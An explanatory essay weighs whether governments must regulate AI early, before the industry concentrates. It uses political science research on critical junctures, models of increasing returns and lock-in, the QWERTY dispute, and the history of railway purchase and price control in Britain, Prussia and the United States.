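# Timing of AI governance: what critical juncture research shows about when options close

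## What critical juncture research says, and the question for AI

AI governance covers the laws, standards, public bodies and agreements through which governments and others try to steer how companies build and use artificial intelligence. Much of the debate concerns content, such as what a safety standard should require or who should pay when a system does damage, but a separate debate concerns timing. Many people who work on AI policy think governments have to act early, because a few companies will soon dominate the industry and it will then be too late to set rules for it. Political scientists have studied a general form of this idea for decades, under the name of critical junctures, and their work offers a way to test it.

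Set out as premises and a conclusion, the claim runs as follows:

1. The AI industry is concentrating: a few firms hold a growing share of it.
2. As the industry concentrates, governments lose governance options.
3. The loss is sharp. Options that are open now will close within a few years and stay closed for a long time.
4. So governments must adopt some measures now, before they know as much as they would like.

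Concentration is the share of a market held by its few largest firms. It must be measured for a specific layer, such as chips, cloud computing or models, because one layer can have three sellers while another has hundreds. A governance option is a measure that a government could in practice adopt and enforce at a given date, such as a public purchase, a break-up, a price rule or a safety standard.

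The conclusion depends heavily on options closing sharply. If they narrow slowly, a government that waits two years will have somewhat fewer options but won't have missed a deadline, and it may learn enough about the technology to end up better off. People who make the argument also tend to assume that a government acting now would choose tolerably well, but if early choices are hard to reverse, any early mistakes will be too.

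### Critical junctures and path dependence

Historical institutionalists are political scientists who explain today's laws, agencies and party systems by the order of past decisions. They often describe history as long stable periods broken by short open ones, called critical junctures. *The Study of Critical Junctures* (Capoccia and Kelemen, 2007) defines a critical juncture as a relatively short period in which actors' choices are much more likely than before or after to affect a lasting outcome. Economic, ideological and organisational constraints loosen during these periods, and powerful people have more options than usual.

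The choice lasts because of path dependence, a process in which earlier choices make some later choices harder through identifiable mechanisms. For instance, firms that train staff and buy equipment to suit a rule then have reason to oppose a different one. Lock-in is the strong case, in which leaving the chosen path is so difficult that actors will not or cannot do it.

Capoccia and Kelemen attach four cautions to their definition, and all of them change how one would test the claim about AI. First, they insist that researchers name the unit of analysis. Political upheaval leaves many institutions untouched, and a single institution can face a critical juncture in quiet times. "AI governance" is too large a unit because the same few years might settle who owns the data centres and leave liability for AI damage unsettled. Nobody can check the statement that "the window is closing" until someone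 specifies which measure it refers to.

A critical juncture must also be short relative to the period it shapes. Ten years can be a critical juncture for an outcome a century later, but hardly for an outcome one year later. Anyone who calls the years since 2023 a critical juncture for AI is therefore predicting that the resulting arrangements will last for decades.

Capoccia and Kelemen count near misses as critical junctures, though researchers often define junctures by the change they brought. In a near miss, change was possible and considered but did not happen. A researcher who studies only successful reforms is selecting cases by their result and cannot learn why other reforms failed. AI bills that almost passed are therefore as informative as those that became law.

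The last caution is that lock-in can come from the decisions of powerful people as well as from small accidents. Economists' accounts of lock-in often start from many small accidents, as when drivers on an imaginary island drift to one side of the road until everyone keeps to it. Capoccia and Kelemen point out that, in reality, Paris got an official keep-right rule in 1794 and Napoleon's conquests spread the French standard across much of Europe. For AI, researchers need to find out which ministers, legislators, judges and company heads could have chosen otherwise.

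### Choice, circumstance and legacy

Other scholars define a critical juncture by its legacy. In their 1991 study of eight Latin American countries, Ruth Berins Collier and David Collier examined the period when each state first gave its labour movement a legal and institutional shape. Some states did this by controlling workers under authoritarian rule, others by mobilising them politically. The Colliers treated the period as a critical juncture because these different approaches left different legacies in parties and regimes. *Building Blocks and Methodological Challenges* (Collier and Munck 2017) makes a legacy a requirement for any critical juncture. Under that rule, a near miss does not qualify, and nothing in AI has qualified so far.

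Collier and Munck also distinguish the shock from the juncture. The attacks of 11 September 2001 were a shock, and the changes to the American legal system afterwards are the candidate juncture. The arrival of capable AI systems is a shock in the same sense, and it may or may not lead to a burst of lasting institution-building. The Great Depression, for example, was a dramatic shock but did not directly contribute to the politics that the Colliers traced.

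James Mahoney, writing on Central America, defines a critical juncture as a point where actors adopt one of two or more options, after which returning to the starting point becomes progressively harder. By this definition, a choice made quickly can take a long time to become hard to reverse. That distinction tends to be missing from the claim about AI.

Soifer (2009), in *What is a Critical Juncture?*, distinguishes permissive conditions, which loosen the constraints on choice, from productive conditions, which make outcomes diverge once those constraints are loosened. The AI claim is almost entirely about permissive conditions: young firms and unsettled rules give governments more freedom to choose, and concentration will take it away. Even if that is right, a government still needs a coalition, a competent agency and a drafted measure to act before that happens.

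Dan Slater and Erica Simmons put more weight on what they call critical antecedents, differences between countries that predate the juncture and combine with choices made during it. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's account of the Black Death is an example. The plague killed 30 to 50 percent of Europe's population and wages rose. Lords in Eastern Europe used their power to cap pay and lords in the West did not, so serfdom grew stronger in the East and feudalism weakened in the West. Nagar and Eaves (2026), in *Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?*, apply this reasoning to AI, which they expect to be another critical juncture. They argue that the faster AI capabilities develop and the more concentrated they become, the more institutions around the world will diverge.

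That is a different claim from the one tested here. Nagar and Eaves describe concentration among countries (the United States and China hold over 80 percent of the world's AI supercomputer performance), and countries can grow apart while each keeps all its options. But their argument raises a problem for the case for acting quickly. If antecedent conditions mostly determine outcomes, a state with weak agencies will write weak AI rules whenever it legislates, so acting sooner gains little.

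Capoccia, in the later handbook chapter *Critical Junctures*, replies that favourable circumstances often go unused until somebody acts on them. He cites Thomas Ertman's work on the British Reform Act of 1832. Demand for parliamentary reform went back to the middle of the eighteenth century, rising in hard times and falling in national emergencies. Ertman credits the eventual breakthrough to the decisions of a few politicians, notably Peel and Wellington. But the demand had also lasted through some eighty years of failure, which counts against a "now or never" reading of the theory.

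### The gradualist view

Some scholars doubt that most institutions follow the pattern of opening and closing. In the introduction to *Beyond Continuity* (2005), Streeck and Thelen complained that researchers understate change in rich democracies by classifying every shift as a minor adjustment that keeps the old system going. In *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, Mahoney and Thelen argue that rules stay stable only if those who benefit from them keep mobilising support, and that every rule leaves gaps in interpretation and enforcement that its opponents can use. They add that important strands of path dependence research treat lock-in as rare.

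Their example is the British House of Lords. The Labour Party, founded in 1900, was committed to abolishing the chamber and had recurring chances to do so in the twentieth century, but never did. However, a Liberal government cut the chamber's powers in 1911, a Conservative one added life peers in 1958, and a Labour one removed most of the hereditary peers at the end of the century. By 2006 this aristocratic body had become a notable defender of civil liberties. Someone looking only at the failure to abolish the chamber would conclude that change was blocked, even though the chamber's functions changed almost completely.

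Gradualists describe several ways such change happens. In layering, reformers add new rules on top of old ones. In conversion, officials or courts turn an existing rule to a new purpose, as when a regulator applies old product-safety law to chatbots. In drift, a rule stays the same but its effect changes as circumstances change. For example, a statute that covers only models trained with more than a fixed amount of computing power will drift if developers learn to reach the same capability with less.

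The two views lead to different expectations about an industry that has already concentrated.

| After concentration | If a critical juncture has closed | If change is gradual |
|---|---|---|
| Governance options | Several vanish together within a few years | They shrink or grow one at a time |
| Source of later reform | An outside shock, such as a war or a crash | Everyday disputes over interpretation, enforcement and amendments |
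| Countries that chose differently early on | They stay apart for decades | They may converge or swap places |
| Position of the dominant firms | Secure until the next shock | Always in need of defence |

On the gradualist view, governments face no deadline, but waiting is still not generally safe. Drift usually favors those who benefit from weak rules, and a public power can fade away over fifteen years without anyone deciding to give it up.

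This research also weakens the case for passing a law early for its own sake. Capoccia reports Steven Levitsky and Victoria Murillo's argument that rules become hard to overturn only when the state enforces them long enough for people to invest in skills and organisations suited to those rules. By that argument, an AI law passed early but never enforced would not become hard to overturn.

### Tipping points and policy windows

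Tipping points are often mistaken for critical junctures. A tipping point is the moment when a cause that has built up over a long time crosses a threshold and the outcome changes fast. Capoccia and Kelemen exclude tipping points from their concept because a cumulative cause raises the probability of the outcome steadily, and no short period gives actors special influence. Suppose AI models concentrate in a few firms because each generation costs more to train than the last. A government could act to similar effect in any of several years before the last serious challenger gives up, even though the year it gives up would look dramatic.

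A policy window is a short period when a problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide, so that a measure can pass. The political scientist John Kingdon developed the idea in the 1980s to explain why some proposals reach a government's agenda while others wait. The idea concerns only whether a measure can pass, so a window can open over something trivial, and after it shuts, another scandal or election may open it again. Advocates who miss a window have to wait an unknown time for the next one, but those who miss a critical juncture lose the chance to shape the outcome, at least until something large disturbs the new order. When campaigners warn that the window for AI rules is closing, they may only mean that public attention will move on, in which case the sensible response is to keep a finished proposal ready for the next window.

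### Four ways delay can cost

Arguments for speed also mix up different costs of waiting, and each of them calls for a different response.

Sometimes a policy option disappears entirely, and after a certain date no government can adopt it. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, are an example. Once thousands of people have copies of a model, no authority can recall it, and a rule requiring tests before release comes too late for that model.

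More often, a measure remains possible but becomes harder to adopt because the installed base (the equipment, contracts and users already in place) has grown. A new rule must convert that base, exempt it or wait it out. Lock-in is the extreme case, in which the change demands more than anyone will accept. Whether an option has closed or is only very difficult depends partly on politics, since governments accept burdens in an emergency that they refuse in a calm year.

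Some measures need years of preparation. A safety regulator cannot work without inspectors, test methods and access to the systems it oversees. Nagar and Eaves warn that the technical information reaching many governments may be months or years behind the frontier, and they point to Britain's AI Security Institute, a state body that tests AI models, as one way to close the gap. Starting this preparation a year later means losing roughly a year of protection, even if every policy option stays open and gets no harder to adopt.

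Finally, people may be harmed before a law is passed. Nagar and Eaves cite a 2024 study of deepfakes, AI-made fakes of real people, on American social media. Platforms removed deepfakes that users reported as copyright infringement but left up those reported as privacy violations, because specific laws covered copyright. Legislators can fill such a gap at any time, but a late law won't help people who have already been harmed.

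The claim about AI has its full force only if waiting would eliminate an option. If waiting would only make the option harder to adopt, a government has to weigh that added difficulty against what it would learn in the meantime. If the government isn't ready to regulate, it can hire staff and build capacity now and settle the final rule later. If the danger is that harm will occur before the government acts, the urgency depends on how soon and how severe the harm is, and may have little to do with how many firms are in the market.

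### Evidence for and against a sharp closing

The strongest evidence that governance options close would be a measure that a government seriously considered before an industry concentrated, and that similar governments tried and failed to adopt afterwards. Capoccia and Kelemen count only alternatives that decision-makers were considering at the time, ideally ones they narrowly rejected. They judge how critical a juncture was by its probability jump, meaning how much it raised the chance of the eventual outcome and how close to certain that outcome became, and by its temporal leverage, meaning how long the effect lasted relative to the juncture. By these standards, an AI measure should have had a real chance of adoption that fell close to zero within a few years and stayed there for much longer than the fall took.

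García-Montoya and Mahoney, in *The Logic of Critical Event Analysis* (2019), set a stricter test for single events. Informed observers must not have expected the event. Judged across the ways things might plausibly have gone, the event must also be well over halfway to being either necessary or sufficient for the outcome, and have more than a trivial degree of both. A failed AI bill would meet this test only if adopting it would probably have changed how the industry ended up, or if its failure would have led to the same result under most other circumstances. They advise checking every such case against the rival hypothesis that many small, unremarkable causes pushed toward the same outcome.

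An option can also look closed only because the same cause keeps operating. Collier and Munck (2022), in their introduction to *Critical Junctures and Historical Legacies*, find broad agreement that a legacy must persist after its original cause has stopped operating. Latin American miners, for example, struck often for decades partly because they kept working in isolated export enclaves. Similarly, a government might decline to regulate AI each year because it still wants growth or fears a rival state. The absence of rules would then look like lock-in, but it would end as soon as the motive did.

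Reforms that succeed late are evidence against the idea that options close sharply. If governments have bought out, broken up or imposed prices on firms decades after those firms came to dominate, then concentration did not remove those options, though it may have made them harder to use. Repeated openings, or a slow and even decline in the odds of reform, would also be evidence against a sharp closing. Even a strong legacy can weaken over time. Collier and Munck relay the point that a chain of highly probable steps soon becomes improbable as a whole. For example, an arrangement with a 95 percent chance of surviving each year has only about a 36 percent chance of surviving twenty years.

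Comparisons between countries help, but latecomers watch other countries and adjust, so their cases are not independent. Time is the harder problem. In 2017 specialists still disagreed about whether Latin America's market reforms of the 1980s and 1990s had left a legacy stable enough to count as a critical juncture, and Taylor Boas and Robert Kaufman thought it too early to say. If two or three decades may be too short, a few years of AI legislation cannot settle the question for AI, and the evidence has to come from industries that concentrated long ago.

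## Models of how early choices become hard to reverse

People who argue that governments must act early on AI need to explain why a choice that is easy this year would be hard in ten years. The best-known explanation comes from economics. An option has increasing returns when each adoption increases the benefit of adopting it again, so an early lead tends to grow. Many goods have diminishing returns instead. As power companies build more dams, they use up the good sites, the next dam costs more, and other ways of making electricity catch up.

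### The urn

*Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (Pierson, 2000) introduces political scientists to increasing returns with a mathematical model called the Pólya urn. The urn starts with one red and one white ball. A ball is drawn at random and returned along with another of the same colour, and this is repeated many times.

If the first ball drawn is red, red's share of the urn rises from 50 to 67 percent. By the thousandth draw the urn holds 1,001 balls, and if about half are red, one more red ball raises the share by about 0.05 of a percentage point, less than 1/300 of the first change. The first red ball also raises red's chance of finishing with the majority from one in two to three in four.

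The urn doesn't produce a winner, so it supports less than people often read into it. The share of red balls settles, but it can settle at any value, and when the urn starts with one red and one white ball, every final share is equally likely. *Path Dependence* (Page 2006) adds that the next draw depends only on how many balls of each color have been drawn so far. Drawing three reds and then a white leaves the urn in the same state as drawing a white and then three reds, whereas historians usually think that the order of events matters too.

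For one colour to take nearly the whole urn, the feedback has to be stronger than proportional. If the odds of drawing each colour follow the square of its share, for example, a colour with 60 percent of the balls is drawn 69 percent of the time. Small leads then grow until one colour holds almost everything, and the early draws largely determine which. Similarly, a firm that wins new customers in proportion to its present share will keep that share, and it will take over the market only if it continues to win more than that. So an argument that leading AI firms will take over the market has to show that the benefits of size are large enough to keep widening their lead, not just that they exist.

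Page also describes an urn in which both colours have increasing returns, but one has such strong returns that it always ends up with everything, regardless of early luck. A firm's dominance alone therefore doesn't show whether it won because of an early accident or would have won anyway.

### Two technologies and a stream of buyers

The economist W. Brian Arthur applied the same idea to a market in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). In his model, two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an outdated one. Buyers arrive one at a time in random order, and each picks a technology and stays with it. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but each adoption makes a technology more valuable to later buyers.

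Suppose a buyer's preferred technology is naturally worth 10 more to them than the other, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 1 to its value. While neither technology is far ahead, buyers choose the one they prefer, and A's lead over B rises and falls as if by coin toss. Once A leads by 11, even buyers who prefer B do better with A, so everybody buys A from then on. Arthur shows that if returns keep rising steadily, one technology is certain to eventually pull far enough ahead to take the whole market. With these numbers, that takes about 120 buyers on average. Someone who knows every buyer's preferences and payoffs, but not the order of arrival, can't predict which technology will win.

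The cost of changing the result also rises quickly. When A leads by 11, a subsidy of slightly more than 1 wins back the buyers who prefer B, but a hundred buyers later it takes more than 101. Arthur concludes that once a market has locked in, small subsidies achieve nothing and a large one can move the whole market to the other technology, so a government that wants a balance between the two has very little room for error. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, adds that buyers' expectations about what others will choose can make lock-in worse.

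In the model, however, the two technologies can share the market indefinitely if the gains from further adoption run out at some point. Lock-in therefore depends on where the returns come from and how long they last. Pierson reports four sources that Arthur identified. High set-up costs are spread over more units as output grows, and people get better at using and improving what they already have. Users also gain from matching each other, as when a railway adopts its neighbours' track gauge or a power company adopts the frequency of the next grid. People also try to back the likely winner, which helps it win.

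### The QWERTY dispute

The most famous example is the typewriter keyboard. In 1873 Christopher Sholes settled on the QWERTY layout because an alphabetical one made his machine jam, and Remington's sewing-machine factory built about a thousand of the machines. Employers bought QWERTY machines, so typists learned QWERTY and schools taught it. August Dvorak introduced a rival layout in 1932, but few people ever used it. David (1985) argued in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* that the market had standardised too early on the wrong system. Dvorak machines were hard to find because nobody trained on them, and this scarcity in turn kept typists from training. David also accepted a claim that a typist who switched would recover the cost of retraining within ten days. If so, typists have missed an easy gain for most of a century.

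The evidence that Dvorak's keyboard was much better than QWERTY is weak. The Library of Congress (2023) recounts a US Navy test with a reported production increase of about 74 percent, but Dvorak was then a Navy commander and efficiency expert himself. Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, reviewed typing experiments and ergonomic research and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior. Three ergonomic studies they cite put Dvorak ahead by 2.3, 5 and 6.2 percent, which may be too small a gain to justify retraining. Kay (2013), in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, goes further and argues that QWERTY and its foreign variants, such as the French AZERTY, met their users' needs efficiently.

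David attributes QWERTY's persistence to scattered decisions by people who could not coordinate. The General Services Administration, the US government's purchasing agency, was a single buyer large enough to order machines and train typists together. In January 1956 it announced an experiment to decide whether federal typewriters should use Dvorak's layout, and within months it decided to stay with QWERTY.

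Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, object that early choices rarely lock in an avoidable failure. A lasting choice is not an avoidable failure if the alternative was no better, or if nobody could have known at the time that it would turn out badly. The troubling case is a remediable one, in which people know or could find out that another path is better and could switch to it at an acceptable cost, but don't. They think this is rare because someone can usually make money by fixing it.

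They discuss an example from Arthur in which the first adopter gets 10 from technology A and only 4 from B, although B becomes better for everyone once more than thirty people have adopted it. Short-sighted adopters all choose A. But the result changes if A and B are towns, each with one landowner who can charge higher rents as the town fills up. With 100 firms expected, the owner of A can afford to spend up to 1,450 on attracting the first arrivals, and the owner of B can afford up to 2,090, so B should win. A patent holder can likewise spend money to attract a technology's first adopters.

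Video recorders fit their account fairly well. Sony began selling its Betamax in April 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. RCA started selling rival VHS machines in the summer of 1977. They could record for four hours, compared with Betamax's two, and within months VHS was outselling Betamax. Under the urn model, Sony's head start should have protected it, but buyers cared more about recording time.

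This is a serious objection to loose claims of lock-in, but it applies only where someone owns the better option and can collect the gains from it. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) limit their finding of no empirical support for lock-in to private markets, and say that less is known outside them.

### Why politics may lock in harder

Pierson starts from that gap. Nobody can patent a constitution, or raise venture capital to build a better legal system and keep the profits. He thinks politics is more prone than markets to self-reinforcement. Money and effort that go into a new party are wasted unless many others join, so people back the parties and groups that already look likely to last. Laws bind everyone, so even people who dislike them adapt to them. Those who hold office can change the rules in their own favour and turn a small advantage into a large one. Because politics has no measure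 like profit, people find it hard to see that a policy is failing, and harder to see why.

In his account, political choices are also harder to undo because the usual correctives are weak. A bad agency rarely faces a competitor that can take its customers away. Politicians tend to look no further than the next election, and changing course causes them trouble immediately while the benefits go to a successor. In 1981, an adviser asked David Stockman, Ronald Reagan's budget director, to deal with Social Security's long-term finances. Stockman declined to spend political capital on "some other guy's problem" in 2010. Lawmakers also deliberately make some rules hard to repeal, to constrain rivals who may later take office.

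Pierson's evidence for this is weaker than his reasoning. He cites Theda Skocpol's work on American voluntary associations that at some point enrolled more than 1 percent of the population (half that for single-sex groups). Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 stayed above that threshold for at least five decades. That is impressive persistence, but more than half fell short, and he gives no comparable figure for companies. He also does not claim that political choices are irreversible. Britain's government moved the country to metric units by making everyone switch at about the same time, which a market could hardly have done. Pierson thinks such changes are possible mainly when the switch itself is easy and the difficulty is coordination.

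Early choices can also become hard to reverse because they crowd out alternatives, not only because of increasing returns. Drawing on Jacob Hacker's history of American health insurance, Page attributes much of the persistence of employer cover to the way each step crowded out other options. During the Second World War, wage controls stopped employers from raising pay but allowed them to add benefits, so firms competed for workers by offering health cover. Unions and workers came to expect it, and the health system that grew up to serve employers made individual plans harder to sustain. The case complicates the argument for early rules, because a hurried measure with another purpose helped to shape American health care for generations.

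### Scoring a critical juncture

Not every early choice has such a long reach, and Capoccia and Kelemen offer a formula for comparing them. The previous section described its two ingredients, the probability jump and the temporal leverage. Put together, they give:

criticalness = (P₂ − P₁) ÷ (1 − ln P₂) × ln(L ÷ J)

P₁ is the lowest probability of the eventual outcome just before or during the juncture, and P₂ is its probability afterwards. J is the length of the juncture, L is the time from its end to the outcome, and ln is the natural logarithm. Because P₁ is the lowest probability, a near miss, in which the old arrangement came close to falling but recovered, can also score.

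The division gives the jump less weight when the outcome remained uncertain. If the outcome was nearly certain after the juncture, the divisor is 1 and the jump counts in full. If P₂ was 0.6, the divisor is about 1.5 and the jump loses a third of its weight. The logarithm in the last term keeps events in the distant past from scoring highest just because they are old. It also makes the score zero when the legacy lasts only as long as the juncture did, and negative when it is shorter.

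| Probability of the outcome | Juncture | Legacy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 0.1 to 0.6 | 2 years | 50 years | 1.07 |
| From 0.1 to 0.6 | 2 years | 4 years | 0.23 |
| From 0.1 to 0.6 | 6 months | 4 years | 0.69 |
| From 0.9 to 0.95 | 2 years | 50 years | 0.15 |

Capoccia and Kelemen offer the formula as an aid to clear argument and do not want historians to calculate actual scores, since nobody can put exact probabilities on past events. The formula also shows that the speed of AI does not by itself make present choices unusually important, although people often infer that it does. If a new generation of technology undoes the results of a choice within four years, the same two-year juncture scores less than a quarter of what it would with a fifty-year legacy. Speed raises the score only if the period of choice shrinks proportionally more than its legacy does. This may well differ between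 choices about AI. A firm's lead in model quality could vanish in a year, while a statute or the ownership of a large data centre may outlast many generations of models.

Capoccia and Kelemen's European example adds another test, which is whether the same actor could have made the same choice later. In the 1950s a low-level German customs official suggested a provision for the Treaty of Rome that let national courts refer questions to the European Court of Justice. Governments accepted it without foreseeing its effects, and it brought the court a steady flow of cases from which it built up European law. Capoccia and Kelemen call this a critical juncture, but not the court's rulings of 1963 and 1964, which gave European law direct force in member states and priority over national law. The court wanted more authority throughout those years and kept receiving suitable cases, so if it had not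 ruled then, it might well have done so later. Similarly, a government that lets an AI bill fail loses much less if the same coalition, with the same motive, will be back in three years.

### Acting before the facts are in

Waiting makes a technology harder to change, but it also brings knowledge. The British scholar David Collingridge described this conflict, now called the Collingridge dilemma or the dilemma of control, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, a government can change its course cheaply but can't foresee the harm well enough to know what to change. By the time the harm is plain, the technology has become part of the economy and daily life, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct if they prove wrong.

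Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, see the same problem in AI. They argue that the case for strong intervention can weaken as knowledge improves, because the intervention may no longer work. They compare this to lockdowns and border closures, which do the most good before a disease has spread. The comparison fits harms that spread on their own, such as a flaw in one model that thousands of products copy, better than it fits questions of ownership or liability, where a late rule can still apply to everyone. Kolt and colleagues also want rules that change as information comes in, a position close to Collingridge's.

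In a hypothetical example, a government thinks a safety rule has a 60 percent chance of being right, which would bring a gain of 100, and a 40 percent chance of being wrong, which would bring a loss of 80. Adopting the rule now has an expected value of 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 80, or 28. If the government waits, it will learn whether the rule is right and adopt it only if it is. The expected value of waiting is then 0.6 × 100, or 60, multiplied by the chance that the government can still adopt the rule by then. Waiting is therefore better if that chance is above 28 ÷ 60, or about 47 percent.

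| Situation | Value of acting now | Waiting wins if the option's chance of surviving is above |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 28 | 47% |
| A wrong rule costs only 40 | 44 | 73% |
| The delay itself costs 10 | 28 | 63% |
| The government is 90% sure the rule is right | 82 | 91% |

If learning takes three years, waiting is better in the first case as long as the option has less than about a 22 percent chance of closing each year. Someone who wants to act at once on a rule this uncertain must therefore believe that options are closing quite fast. The argument for acting early is much stronger when the government is already confident in the rule, or when the rule is easy to repeal and mistakes therefore do less harm.

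Waiting is better than acting now only if the government learns something in the meantime. If it would know no more in three years than it does today, waiting can't be worth more than 28, and any risk of losing the option makes it worse than acting now. The government could also legislate now for a reserved power, a legal power that it leaves unused until needed. If that guaranteed the option at a cost of 5, it would be worth 60 − 5, or 55, compared with 28 from acting now. It would also be better than simply waiting, unless the option had more than a 92 percent chance of surviving anyway.

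The calculation leaves out several things. It treats an option as either open or closed, so the 100 never shrinks as the measure gets harder to adopt. The government's choice may also affect what it learns. Inspectors who enforce a modest rule find out things about AI companies that officials who wait never will, while a strict rule may stop the experiments that would have shown whether it was needed. A wrong rule can acquire defenders and stay in force for decades, so 80 may be far too low an estimate of the harm. Averaging also gives a small chance of an irreversible disaster no more weight than any other loss with the same average, which many people would reject. Finally, companies that expect a rule in three years may use the time to build up an installed base or lobby to eliminate the option.

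## Railways

Railways are the oldest of the modern network industries, so they offer the longest record of what governments could still do after private companies had built a system and grown large. Steam railways spread from Britain after 1830. A second line between the same towns doubles the cost of land and track. According to a historian's essay on the website Bunk, by the 1880s leading American managers and some economists were calling railways natural monopolies, meaning markets that one firm can serve more cheaply than two or more. Over the following century governments bought railways, capped their prices, imposed a common track width and required safety equipment. They did most of this late, and the reasons for the delay differed by measure.

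### Different paths with the same technology

European and American governments adopted the same British invention but organised it very differently. *Forging industrial policy* (Dobbin, 1994) compares the United States, Britain and France. In France, state engineers planned the main lines and companies ran them under long leases. In Britain, private promoters chose the routes, and policy mostly protected each company from rivals and officials. American states and towns first subsidised railways heavily, but after many of those investments went bad, the federal government began enforcing competition.

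Dobbin rejects the usual explanations, pressure from interest groups and the needs of the industry, and traces the differences between countries' railway policies to ideas about order that each country's political institutions already embodied. If he is right, the important choices came before the railways did, and a railway law passed five years sooner would have changed little. In *Exploring railway conjunctions*, a review of the book, Divall objects that Dobbin pays too little attention to how people negotiated policies, including the ones that failed. The failed policies matter here because they would show whether a country came close to choosing differently.

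Dunlavy (1994), in *Politics and Industrialization*, found that authoritarian Prussia gave its railway companies more freedom in the 1830s and 1840s than the democratic American states did. One reason was a Prussian law of 1820 that barred the king from new borrowing without the consent of a national parliament, which he did not want to summon. His government therefore left the first lines to private investors, while American legislatures bought shares in railways and wrote limits on their rates into company charters. Later in the century, Prussia built and bought railways, while the American states withdrew from ownership.

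Gerald Berk, in *Alternative Tracks* (1997), puts the decisive period later still, between 1865 and 1917, decades after the first lines opened. He argues that a rival network of regional railways under closer public control was just as efficient as the giant national systems of the United States, and that the national systems won because of choices made by judges, Congress and officials. Federal judges, for example, kept large bankrupt systems whole and made their creditors accept less. The claim of equal efficiency is hard to test because the regional network never had to carry a continent's traffic.

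Early government decisions about railway ownership, at least, did not always last. Prussia nationalised its main lines from 1879, the French state took majority control of its railways in 1938, and Britain nationalised its railways in 1948 after more than a century of private ownership. Of these four, only the United States kept its main freight lines private, apart from a federal rescue of bankrupt north-eastern companies in the 1970s.

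### Public purchase

Britain's Parliament considered buying the railways while they were still young. In 1844 William Gladstone, the minister responsible for them in Robert Peel's Conservative government, introduced a bill that would have let the state buy any new railway after 15 years, on a month's notice. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, 16 of the bill's 48 clauses dealt with purchase. The companies lobbied against it and Gladstone made concessions. The Act that passed, reproduced in the Irish Statute Book as the *Railway Regulation Act, 1844*, required the Treasury to wait 21 years, give three months' notice and pay 25 times the railway's annual profits.

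Gladstone also used the threat of a state takeover to press the companies to cut fares for poorer passengers (Farnworth, 2020, *British Railways*). The Act separately required new lines to run at least one train a day at no more than a penny a mile, and that rule took effect at once.

No government ever used the purchase clause, partly because of how it was drafted. It exempted every line that Parliament had authorised before the 1844 session (Irish Statute Book), including the main routes from London to Birmingham and Bristol. According to an 1865 article now in Dickens Journals Online, the state could buy five-sixths of railway mileage when the 21 years ran out that year. But many of those newer lines depended on the exempt trunk routes for their traffic. The Act also forbade the Treasury to give notice of purchase until Parliament had voted the money, and it expressly left the policy to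 later legislators (Irish Statute Book). A future Parliament could have passed a new law giving itself the same right, so the clause added little beyond a formula for the price and a warning to investors.

The price was not obviously too high. A company with profits of £100,000 a year would have cost £2.5 million. A government that borrowed this sum at 3.5 percent would have paid £87,500 a year in interest and collected £100,000, as long as profits did not fall. The price rose with profits, so waiting made the purchase more expensive, but the state would also have bought a more profitable company.

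In 1888 an MP who regretted that the state had not used its power to buy the railways told the Commons what it had lost. He said the companies' receipts had risen from £5–6 million in 1844 to more than £15 million in 1852 (Hansard, *Government Control of Railways*). His figures overstate the loss, since much of the growth came from new lines that the state would also have had to pay for.

The stronger obstacle was political. A royal commission that sat from 1865 to 1867 advised against purchase, and most politicians distrusted state management of business. The previous section calculated a high value for a reserved power, but on the assumption that a government would act once it knew enough. In 1865 Britain had the legal power to buy the railways and twenty years of experience with private ones, but no majority in favour of buying them.

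The majority for public ownership came eighty years later, after two world wars. The government ran the railways during the First World War and considered nationalising them afterwards, but decided against it. The Railways Act of 1921 instead merged some 120 companies into four. The state took control again during the Second World War, and the war left the track and trains worn out. Labour won a large majority in 1945 on a programme of public ownership, and the state took over the four companies on 1 January 1948. Parliament ignored the formula of 1844 and paid shareholders in government stock at a value based on share prices. The 1921 mergers had, if anything, made the purchase simpler, because ministers dealt with four boards instead of more than a hundred.

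Prussia used the option much sooner. Its railway law of 1838 also reserved a right to buy a line thirty years after it opened, at 25 times the average dividend. In the 1870s the chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, tried to bring all German railways under the new empire, but the other German states resisted. Prussia then bought its own. Starting in 1879 it negotiated with one large company after another, usually exchanging their shares for state bonds, and by the middle of the 1880s it owned most of the main lines. By then Prussia's companies, like Britain's, had been building track for decades. Existing track may even help a buyer, since the owners cannot move it abroad. But Prussia also had a government that wanted the railways, both to control freight rates and to gain income that parliament could not easily cut off.

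British legislators later wrote similar purchase rights into laws on other networks, including electricity supply.

### Control of prices

American farmers and merchants complained in the 1870s and 1880s that railways gave secret discounts to large customers and charged more for short journeys on routes without competition than for longer journeys on routes with it. Several states set maximum rates. In 1886 the Supreme Court ruled that states could not do so for journeys that crossed state lines, and in February 1887 Congress passed the Interstate Commerce Act to regulate those journeys. The Act required reasonable rates, restricted the higher charges for short journeys, banned agreements to pool traffic and created the Interstate Commerce Commission to enforce these rules.

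*Collusive Investments in Technological Compatibility* (Gross, 2019) cites research finding that the Act made little difference at first and may even have helped the companies keep prices stable. In the South, a cartel of railways and steamship lines had been sharing out traffic since 1875. When the Act made that illegal, the cartel switched to fining members who cut prices. The Sherman Act of 1890, a general law against such combinations, then broke up the cartel over several years.

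The Supreme Court then took away most of the Interstate Commerce Commission's remaining power. In May 1897, in a case against the Cincinnati, New Orleans and Texas Pacific Railway, it held that the commission could call an existing rate unreasonable but could not set one for the future. In November it ruled that competition at the far end of a route could justify charging more for a shorter journey along it, a justification companies could use almost everywhere. Judges closed the option of price control ten years after Congress had opened it, by reading a vaguely worded statute narrowly.

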